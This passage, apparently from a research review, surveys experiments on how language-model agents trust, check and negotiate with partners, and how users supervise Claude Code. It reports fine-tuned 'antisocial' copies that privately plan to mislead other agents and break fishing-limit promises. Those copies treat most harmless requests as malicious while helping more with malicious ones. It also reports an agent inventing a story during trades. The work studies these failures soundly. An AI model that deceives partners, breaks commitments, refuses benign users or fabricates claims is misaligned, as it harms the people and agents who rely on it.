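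The antisocial copies averaged 1.7 out of 5 on a questionnaire about trust in people, compared with 4.0 for the original model. Each copy also played a trust game as the first player, with $10. Before choosing how much to send, it saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had been either generous or exploitative. In some versions the record was the same, but a random device decided how much to return. The table shows the average amounts sent.

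| Who decides the return, and their record | Original model | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial copies distrusted people, most of all users of AI assistants, but were not cautious with money in general. They sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record and $7.20 to a device with the same record. This looks like an extreme form of betrayal aversion. Sending money to the device was also a bad bet, because it had returned very little in ten exchanges. Whatever the device did not return went to another participant, so the copies may have sent the money out of generosity, or may have paid little attention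 to the record.

Other amounts are hard to explain as trust. The original model sent $1.50 to a person with no record and $3.90 to one with a record of exploiting others. The prosocial copies sent nothing to a person whose record showed three exploitative exchanges, but $4.30 when it showed ten. The antisocial copies sent $3.50 to a person with no record, more than the original model did, although they scored far lower on the questionnaire and predicted a smaller return.

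Much of that $3.50 may reflect generosity rather than trust. In a version where the other player could not return any money, the antisocial copies still gave a person $3.00 on average, though the amount varied widely among the three copies. The two versions used different sets of prompts, so the $0.50 difference is only a rough estimate of how much was due to trust. Differences between copies that played the same version are better evidence than any single amount.

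Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and got some of the same results. Its prosocial copies again sent more to an unfamiliar person ($3.40) than its antisocial copies did ($1.10). But this time the antisocial copies sent less than the original model, which sent $2.30, and they expected slightly more back than the prosocial copies did. The antisocial copies also sent more to an exploitative device ($3.50) than to an exploitative person ($1.50). But the prosocial copies sent the device $6.50, so the antisocial copies' greater willingness to rely on a device, found in Qwen, did not appear in OLMo.

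The training also affected behaviour in a group. Five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately chose how much to catch, then saw one another's catches and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons, 50 tons remained and the lake refilled, so the group could keep fishing indefinitely.

Groups of five original Qwen models kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing for the full 12 months in all five runs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one agent with an antisocial copy, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. The antisocial agent took an average of 23 tons of fish in the first month, which left only about 37 tons to regrow. In every run, its private notes from that month included a plan to mislead the others.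 It broke its promise in 82% of the months after it had agreed to keep to a limit.

With OLMo, no group with one antisocial agent lasted 12 months either, but only 7 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent did. Groups of only prosocial copies lasted the year in 6 of 15 runs with Qwen and in none with OLMo, worse than the original models in both cases. The training left some copies prone to producing the wrong kind of text, which may have contributed to the poor results, so they do not show that a favourable view of users makes agents less cooperative.

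The lake experiment is better evidence about trustworthiness than about trust. An agent that only distrusted the others might also take fish early, before they could, but it would have no need to promise restraint and then break its word. Training on stories about exploitative users seems to have made the copies exploitative themselves. A rating of how well their answers to open-ended questions fitted human values fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. The copies may therefore have sent low amounts in trust games partly because their character had changed more generally, and not only because they thought less of users.

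Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Training on text about misbehaving AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and choices, and sad stories in which nobody was at fault did not make the model suspicious of users. Even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, agreement with their account of users was 64%, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

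The antisocial copies' suspicion carried over to everyday requests. They saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, while the original model and the other copies did so for at most 2%. Yet the antisocial copies were also more willing than the original to help with malicious requests, so their suspicion of users did not make them more careful.

### What the human methods assume

When economists measure someone's trust with a trust game, they assume that the person's preferences are fairly stable. Some models are similarly stable. In Plebe's simulations, GPT-4o-mini's acceptance rate differed by only 2 percentage points between the fire, farm and school scenarios, while Llama-2-13B's differed by 19. In Ou and colleagues' repeated games, the chatbots' reactions to their partner's moves seemed mostly random.

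The goal a model is given can affect its behaviour more than any stable tendency does. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds with a program that always returned nothing, always returned half or always returned everything. When the program returned everything, OpenAI's o3-mini earned about $120 of a possible $300 if told to maximise profit, and the full $300 if told to seek risk. When the program returned nothing, o3-mini ended with no money if told to seek risk. DeepSeek-R1 adapted better, partly by sending small amounts first to test the program.

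A model's trust score therefore means little without the instructions that produced it. This is more of a problem for researchers comparing models, because a different prompt could change the ranking. A company whose agent always works under the same instructions can test it under those instructions.

Experimenters pay human participants so that their choices have real consequences. A model loses nothing whether it sends $10 or $100,000, though the description of the stakes can still affect its choice. When nothing was done to build trust, Gemini invested 58% of its budget in Buyl and colleagues' low-stakes games and 33% in the high-stakes ones, while DeepSeek invested 75% in both. These figures show how models respond to imaginary money, and an agent that spends a real budget, or that fails its task if its partner lets it down, may choose differently. Tests like Plebe's simulations, in which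 a bad partner prevents the agent from finishing its work, are closer to the decisions that agents face in use.

Experimenters also prefer participants who do not already know the experiment, but language models have probably read about the trust game many times, including its rules, theoretical solution and average results. In one of Li and colleagues' ten-round games, o1-mini described the situation as a "one-shot game" and chose the textbook solution of sending nothing, so it could not learn how its partner would have responded. It may have recalled the standard problem instead of considering the one it was given, although poor planning could have led to the same choice.

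Yan and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to this problem because they describe the standard game and mention behavioural economics in their prompt. GPT-4.1's forecasts may match the human average because its training data included that average. Researchers could reduce the risk by changing the multiplier, presenting the game as an ordinary business decision, or comparing models with human results made public after training ended.

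Memory is less of a problem when researchers compare versions of the same model. Kumar and colleagues' prosocial and antisocial copies all started with the same knowledge of the trust game, so this knowledge cannot easily explain the differences in how they treated people. The same is true of Buyl and colleagues' comparison of a model before and after a friendly chat. The evidence that training and conversation can change a model's behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that any model trusts as people do.

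## How language-model agents check, rely on and negotiate with partners

In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave language models tasks that a bad partner could spoil, and recorded which partners the models checked, relied on and accepted proposals from.

### Checking as a sign of trust

In the escape-room game, Chen had three copies of a model play alongside a fourth agent, D, whose answers followed a script. Every agent started each game with four coins. If the team escaped, each survivor scored the coins it had left, and everyone else scored nothing.

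Each model played some games with notes on earlier games and others without notes, in which every teammate was a stranger. The table shows the average number of checks a team made per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
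| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, cut its checking by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro all checked more when D had made a mistake, so they were responding to D's record and had not only learned that checks cost money.

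It is less clear that the measure captures trust in D in particular. Chen also reports the average share of checks that concerned D's puzzle. Multiplying that share by the average number of checks suggests that GPT-5.1's checks of D's puzzle fell from about 0.2 to 0.1 per game, while its checks of the other puzzles fell from 2.6 to 0.4. Most of the drop therefore came from checking the other copies of GPT-5.1 less. The models may have come to trust the whole team, or a routine that kept working. One Opus agent justified not checking by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games.

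### Suspicion after a failure

Agents in the game never see D give a wrong answer. They have to infer D's error from teammates endorsing different answers to the same puzzle, or from an agent dying after it submits a password.

D failed once, in the first game, and was right in the next ten. Opus and GPT-5.1 still checked more than they did with a D that had never failed, though less than they checked strangers. Gemini Pro checked as much as if it had no history with the team. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a D that had never failed.

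Comparing each model with its memoryless version, Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro focus their checks on the culprit, D, while Opus and Sonnet recheck the whole team. D's share of checks rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini Pro, but stayed at about 24% for Opus and Sonnet. A comparison with the teams whose D never failed gives a different result. The figures below are approximate because they again multiply two averages.

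| Model | Checks of D per game: D always right | Checks of D: one early failure | Checks of others: D always right | Checks of others: one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

By this second comparison, only GPT-5.1 aimed most of its extra checks at D. Gemini Pro added more checks of teammates that had done nothing wrong than of D. This comparison is more useful to a company running a team of agents, because it shows how much one unreliable agent adds to the cost of the whole system.

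Trust also fell after it had formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet 2.9 instead of 2.2. Checking declined again as D kept giving right answers, but for most models it did not return to its lowest level within the 11 games.

The models also focused more of their later checks on D when its failures came close together. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's later checks and 53% of Opus's were of D's puzzle, compared with 24% and 37% when D failed in games 1 and 5. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

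A simple count of outcomes cannot explain why this suspicion lasted. From game 6 on, D has the same totals in both schedules, so a beta reputation system would give it the same score in each, starting at 4/7, or 0.57. Chen suggests that the models compress the record into a story when they write their notes, and that two failures in a row make for a simple story in which D is unreliable.

The pattern is not entirely consistent. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, 27% of Opus's checks concerned D, a smaller share than when the failures were spread out. The 27% is an average that includes the three games before D had failed, but even in the last three games the share was 39%, compared with 55% after two failures at the start. Chen ran each schedule with failures only ten times per model, and the one without failures five times, so differences between models could easily change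 in a larger experiment.

### When checking costs more than it saves

GPT-5.1 checked least and earned the most coins under every schedule, while Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and earned the fewest. In the schedules with failures, only 44% of Flash's agents survived, and 99% of the deaths were because nobody had submitted a password.

Chen argues from this that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible would not make them safe. The argument holds where delay is dangerous, as in this game. If a team could wait safely, Flash's caution would have lost it coins but no lives. The best policy also depended on the partner. Gemini Pro scored 3.8 coins per agent with a reliable D, almost as many as GPT-5.1, but only 1.9 when D failed in games 1 and 5.

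Chen's game shows how much models check, but not how much they should. Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios in which a program can calculate the best choice. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or take over. The prompt states all the odds and costs. The program works backwards from the last decision and gives every action a total cost:

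expected cost now + expected cost later if every later choice is the best one.

In one scenario, a partner can do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The agent can delegate each job to the partner or pay for a backup, which guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or weak.

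Suppose the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The probability that the partner is good at X rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.72, or 0.875. Allowing for the possible update lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner would then succeed at the last job with probability 0.735, so delegating it costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, less than the backup. If the partner fails the first job, the same steps give a success probability of 0.51 and an average cost of 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of job Y should not affect this choice, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

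| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions right | Unneeded tests bought, out of 32 chances | Right first choice when learning is worth a short-term cost, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
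| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Some of the errors by DeepSeek and Qwen were answers that the scoring program could not read, and these ended the scenario early. Each model also ran each scenario only once, so the results do not show how much its choices would vary between runs.

The unneeded tests come from scenarios in which a model can test one of two partners before work starts. In one of them, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a source. The result would lower the expected cost of later decisions from 10.009 to 9.962, a saving of 0.046. The fee brings the total to 10.262, so the team should skip the test. Six of the seven models bought it. The mistake raises the total cost by only 2.5%, but an agent that makes it before every task adds that cost each time.

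Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 would not have lowered later costs even if they had been free. Some models also skipped tests worth buying, as Haiku did in 8 of 42 cases.

### Responding to evidence and responding well

Chu and Huang also gave models 36 pairs of histories that differed in what had happened or in how the partner worked. In one pair, a partner's work under a basic contract either passed or failed a quality check. The cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive performance contract after a fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a fail.

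Both models correctly became more cautious when the partner failed, but they bought too much protection in both cases. An evaluator who looked only for a change in behaviour would have missed this. Sonnet changed or kept its choice as it should have in all 36 pairs, but both choices were right in only 31.

Agents can make a similar mistake when choosing which partner to help. In an assembly task, Sonnet could support either of two contributors for the same fee. Support would raise the first contributor's chance of success from 55% to 78%, and the second's from 69% to 85%. Sonnet chose the first, where the improvement was larger, but supporting the second had a lower expected total cost (12.4 instead of 14.3) because of how the later work used the two contributions.

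Chen's results call for the same caution. They show that models respond to D's record, but a drop from 2.8 checks to 0.4 shows good judgement only if 0.4 is close to the right number.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In ordinary use, an agent is rarely given its partner's failure rates or an explicit option to test it. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks in which the model had to notice another agent's mistake itself. In each of 1,000 tasks, the main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a set of conditions, and calculate a figure such as that candidate's total pay. It gets the facts by questioning other agents, each of which holds some of the records.

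In one version of each task, a colleague at first answers a slightly different question. For example, it reports a failed clearance from April when the task requires the one from March. If the main agent explicitly asks for the March record, it gets it. Four of the models also took part in Chu and Huang's experiment.

| Model | All three decisions right, with odds and costs stated | Right answer with reliable colleagues | Right answer when a colleague answers the wrong question |
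|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 98.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 99.3% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 92.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 7.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost perfect decisions when the prompt gave the odds, but it asked no corrective question in more than half of the tasks where a colleague answered the wrong question. Not all strong models share this weakness. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.7% with reliable colleagues and 90.7% when one answered the wrong question.

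Sol coped much better with a colleague that did not reply to the first request (97.4%), and somewhat better with one whose reply was too vague (77.0%). A record from the wrong month is harder to catch than a missing reply because it looks like an answer. Models therefore tend to check too much when they are offered a check and too little when they have to notice for themselves that one is needed. To find out whether an agent will catch its partners' mistakes, a developer has to plant some without telling the agent.

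### Finding out who is reliable

Often an agent can also choose its partner. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models try out unfamiliar partners before settling on one. In the simplest test, a model delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either partner A, which was right 60% of the time, or partner B, which was right 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each partner and how often that partner had been right. The researchers also told the model that a partner it had tried only a few times might be underexplored.

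Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. After *t* questions, it gives a partner that has answered *n* of them the score

success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*),

and picks the partner with the higher score. Suppose that after ten questions A has got one of two right and B six of eight. A scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 and B scores 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29, so the algorithm tries A again despite its worse record. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

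Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually gave nearly all the questions to one partner, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. With success rates this close, choosing the worse partner loses about five correct answers in 50, and even 25 trials of each partner would often fail to show which was better. The failure is clearer in a version where A was right only 10% of the time. Qwen still often gave A almost every question. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but less than the algorithm.

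Chen's agents could not avoid D, so D had a chance to win back their trust. If they had been able to replace D after the first game, just as these models could stop using a partner, D might never have regained that trust.

Choi and colleagues also had four models answer difficult science questions and choose, in each of three rounds, whose answer to consult. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. Qwen was a reasonable first choice, although Choi and colleagues describe it as an arbitrary early favourite. On its own it answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% for Mistral 7B. But Mistral improved after consulting the others, which GPT-5 could have found out only by trying it again. Mistral got 46% to 48% right in later rounds, while Qwen got at most 34%.

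On these questions, agents told to balance exploring and exploiting ended the first phase of the experiment with 43% of answers right on average, while agents that chose partners at random got 47%. On mathematics problems, the instructed agents did better than the random ones. A method that Choi and colleagues designed, which adds a bonus for uncertainty much as UCB does, outperformed both groups on both tasks. However, it learns from the correct answers, which an agent outside a test often does not have. With four stronger models of more similar ability, the method had no clear advantage in choosing partners, because a poor choice made little difference.

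Chu and Huang found the same reluctance to accept a higher immediate cost for information when that information comes from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. If it reserves both, it learns only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser tells it whether that adviser was right, which improves its later choices enough to lower the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the lower immediate cost in all 15 scenarios of this type, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.

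Yet seven of these 15 scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could get the same kind of information about a partner only by buying an audit, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven. It chose the informative way of dividing the work in none of the matching scenarios. Sonnet would therefore have seemed a good judge of when to learn about partners in a test that offered only audits, and a poor one in a test that offered only divisions of work.

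Agents may also defer too readily to a model labelled a specialist. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents rarely declined help from a specialist model that was worse at the task than their own general model. The paper suggests that they either assume specialists are better or never test their own answers for comparison.

### Negotiating with a hidden obstructor

In the experiments so far, an agent's trust mainly affects its own task, but in a negotiation several parties have to act on their trust at once. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues and four options per issue. Each party had private scores for the options and a private value for ending without a deal. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's, and each game lasted up to 15 rounds. The same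 parties played 20 games about different projects.

One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four were honest, and in every game several deals would have left all four better off than no deal. They could have passed any of these without the fifth party. Some of the honest agents were instructed to hold out for more than a barely acceptable deal.

After each game, agents read the public record and scored one another from 0 to 1. Only these scores carried over to the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them:

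- **Counting.** The model counts good acts, such as keeping a commitment, and bad ones, such as raising a new objection without explanation once others have met the old one. A program turns the counts into a score with the beta reputation formula.
- **Rubric.** The model works out five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal, and chooses how to weight them.
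- **Free judgement.** The model picks its own criteria and rates each party.

With the rubric and free judgement, the new score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest rating. A party that starts at 0.5 and is rated 0.1 in two successive games falls to 0.38 and then 0.30.

In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, agents gave the obstructor the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. The best method depended on the model. Over all 20 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash singled out the obstructor 98% of the time with free judgement and 74% to 77% of the time with the rubric. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 75% to 89% of the time with free judgement and 95% to 97% of the time with the rubric. Counting was never the best method, but its rate stayed between 89% and 96% for both models.

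Agents that were free to judge trust for themselves also disagreed about what it is. In one condition, Grok's hard bargainers gave the obstructor an average trust score of 0.56, while its more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took the obstructor's constant rejections as a sign of reliability, although the rejections only made it predictable.

### From scores to agreements

Finding the obstructor did not by itself produce more deals. Some agents received only their scores and a definition of what the scores meant. Others also received instructions for using them, such as to consider settling when trusted parties back an acceptable deal. The table shows how often negotiations with free-judgement scores ended in agreement.

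| Model and honest parties | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 33.5% |

The largest gain was 23 points, for Grok with one hard bargainer. Scores without instructions produced no statistically significant gain for either model with any scoring method, although Gemini's 12-point rise in the last row suggests they may sometimes help. The last column tests whether the instructions would have worked with any scores. Random scores raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 10 points, which could be chance, and real scores raised it by 13 points more. So the instructions helped mainly when the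 scores were informative.

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the agreement a model loses by not making the best use of the trust scores it has:

gap = highest agreement rate possible with the same scores − actual agreement rate.

The highest rate is what the model would reach with the best possible instructions for using its scores. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises the rate, the gap is at least as large as the increase. Sarker and colleagues therefore took the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions, gave them to Grok agents with instructions, and reran the negotiations.

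With one hard bargainer and scores from counting, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Better use of the same scores could have saved at least 47% of the failed negotiations. The gap was at least 28 points when the scores came from the rubric and at least 16.5 when they came from free judgement. Part of the 30.5-point gap may reflect harm done by unexplained scores, because Grok agents with no scores had agreed 45.5% of the time. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

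A deal could survive one rejection but not two. The obstructor usually cast one, so one honest agent could sink the deal by also rejecting it. In the setting with two hard bargainers, a single honest holdout sank the deal in about 90% of the failed negotiations among Gemini agents with trust scores. The agents' private reasoning shows that the holdout had usually identified the obstructor, but it recognised in fewer than 1% of cases that the obstructor's rejection made its own vote decisive, even though the instructions explained this. Grok's agents acted on that explanation, while Gemini's usually ignored or set aside their trust in the proposer when they cast the deciding vote.

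The evidence for a large gap comes from one model in one of the two settings. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed about 95% of the time without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

### Help that reaches the decision

In a related test on 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, so the models only had to choose an action. Where the models had the same history with and without these probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors and made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six and made five. Qwen got all three decisions right in 20 scenarios instead of 12, but mostly because more of its answers were readable.

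Choi and colleagues tried two stronger kinds of help with Qwen2.5-7B, in a test where one partner was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without help, the model ended 50% of runs favouring the worse partner. This fell to 23% when its instructions included the UCB formula, and to zero when it had a calculator that worked out the scores.

These results suggest that help works better the closer it brings the agent to a decision. An agent given a probability still has to work out the consequences of each action. Sarker and colleagues' instructions go further by connecting trust to votes, and with the calculator, the agent only has to pick the larger number. A program could make that choice instead, which makes sense when the agent's main job is something else.

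### Trust and cooperation

Sarker and colleagues' agents accepted more offers from parties they trusted, but distrust of the obstructor also helped the others agree. Among the proposals analysed, the share designed to pass without the obstructor's vote was at most 13% without scores, compared with 41% to 52% with scores and instructions. Trust never led an agent to accept a deal that was worse for it than no deal.

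Agreement is also a poor measure of success on its own. GPT-5.4-mini reached agreement in 99.5% of negotiations when it answered without reasoning first, but it often accepted deals that left it worse off than if it had made no deal.

Chen's agents gained from trust because they saved coins and acted sooner. But D's mistakes followed a fixed schedule, and Choi and colleagues' two partners had fixed success rates. The trust-based defectors in Han and colleagues' simulations instead wait until their partners have stopped checking before defecting. GPT-5.1 would be vulnerable to such a partner because, once it trusted its team, it checked D's puzzle about once in 17 games. Its first sign of a betrayal would probably be the death of the agent that submitted the password.

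## Trust in deployed agents and online markets

In most experiments so far, researchers controlled how reliable the partner was. Online markets show what strangers will pay for a partner with a good record, and logs from AI agents in daily use show how often people check the agents.

### What a good name is worth

Buyers on eBay usually pay before they see the goods, so they look at how earlier buyers rated the seller. Established sellers may get higher prices because of their ratings, or because they have better goods and write better descriptions. To isolate the effect of reputation, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

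On a $20 lot, the difference is $1.62. If buyers lose the whole price when a deal fails and care only about average results, they acted as though a new seller was about 8% less likely to deliver than the established one. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared fairly new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two bad ratings did not change what buyers would pay, although a beta reputation system would have sharply lowered these sellers' scores.

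The size of the premium limits how much cheating it can deter. A dealer who sells 100 such lots a month earns an extra $162 a month from his established name. Cheating one buyer out of $20 would not be worth the risk to that name, but a single $10,000 fraud would bring in more than five years of the premium.

Ratings can also become less informative over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden found that ratings in an online labour market rose over the years, and attributed much of the rise to raters' reluctance to harm the people they rated. Suppose three quarters of disappointed customers give a good rating anyway. A seller who fails 20 customers in 100 then gets 95% good ratings, and one who fails four gets 99%, so a 16-point gap in success rates appears as a four-point gap in ratings. An agent that treated these ratings as probabilities of success would trust both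 sellers too much, especially the worse one. Language models that flatter their partners might inflate ratings in the same way.

### Letting coding agents work unchecked

By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code long asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more used it over 40% of the time, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that users steadily build up trust.

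The trust-based players in Han and colleagues' simulations behave similarly, checking less after a run of good conduct. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, and they may also have given the agent harder work that needed more correction. A fall in approvals therefore does not mean an equal fall in checking.

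Several things besides trust could explain the rise in automatic approval:

- **Preference.** Anthropic points out that some users may simply have changed the default to suit themselves as they got to know the product.
- **Tedium.** In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
- **Dropout.** People who distrusted the agent from the start probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group could look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed.
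- **Stakes.** An experienced user may have learned to run the agent on a copy of the project, where a mistake does little damage.

The approval rate is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They could be refusing exactly the harmful actions, which would make them perfect supervisors, or refusing 3% at random and letting through 97% of the harmful ones. To find out which, a researcher would have to plant some harmful requests and count how many of them users refuse. To separate trust from convenience, the researcher could also make approval quicker for some users chosen at random. If those users then checked more, the others had been approving to save effort rather than because they trusted the agent.

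In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most paid plans. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. The new default makes future logs less useful for measuring trust, since many users will be in auto mode without having chosen it.

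People delegate some kinds of decision more than others. In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the execution decisions. Users may plan for themselves because they doubt the agent's judgement about what to build, or because only they know what they want.

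### Agents that trade for people

Users have some chance of spotting an error in code an agent writes, but it is harder for them to judge how well an agent negotiates, because they never see what a better negotiator would have got. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with a real market. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

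Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants did not know that the models differed.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
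| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

These differences matter because the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

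Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to an agent's negotiating ability. A customer could trust a weak negotiator for years without seeing any evidence that it was weak. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what it sold or the prices it got, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by users who gave that instruction.

The experiment provides less evidence about trust between the agents, because they took few risks with one another. Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would go ahead, and the people behind the agents were colleagues who met to hand over the goods. One agent made up a story about moving into a new home. The story did no harm when the agents were arranging an outing with a dog, but a buyer who relied on an invented description of a bicycle would lose money.

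### Deciding which agents to believe

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported tests of how Claude models behave in groups. In one, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout described part of the situation, with some overlap between reports. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, so it had to notice when reports contradicted one another.

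As one scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to a program that ignores the lying scout once two other scouts have contradicted it.

A second test required agents to believe a lone dissenter. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts everyone knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Some of the groups' failures may have occurred because agents never mentioned what they knew, rather than because the others didn't trust them.

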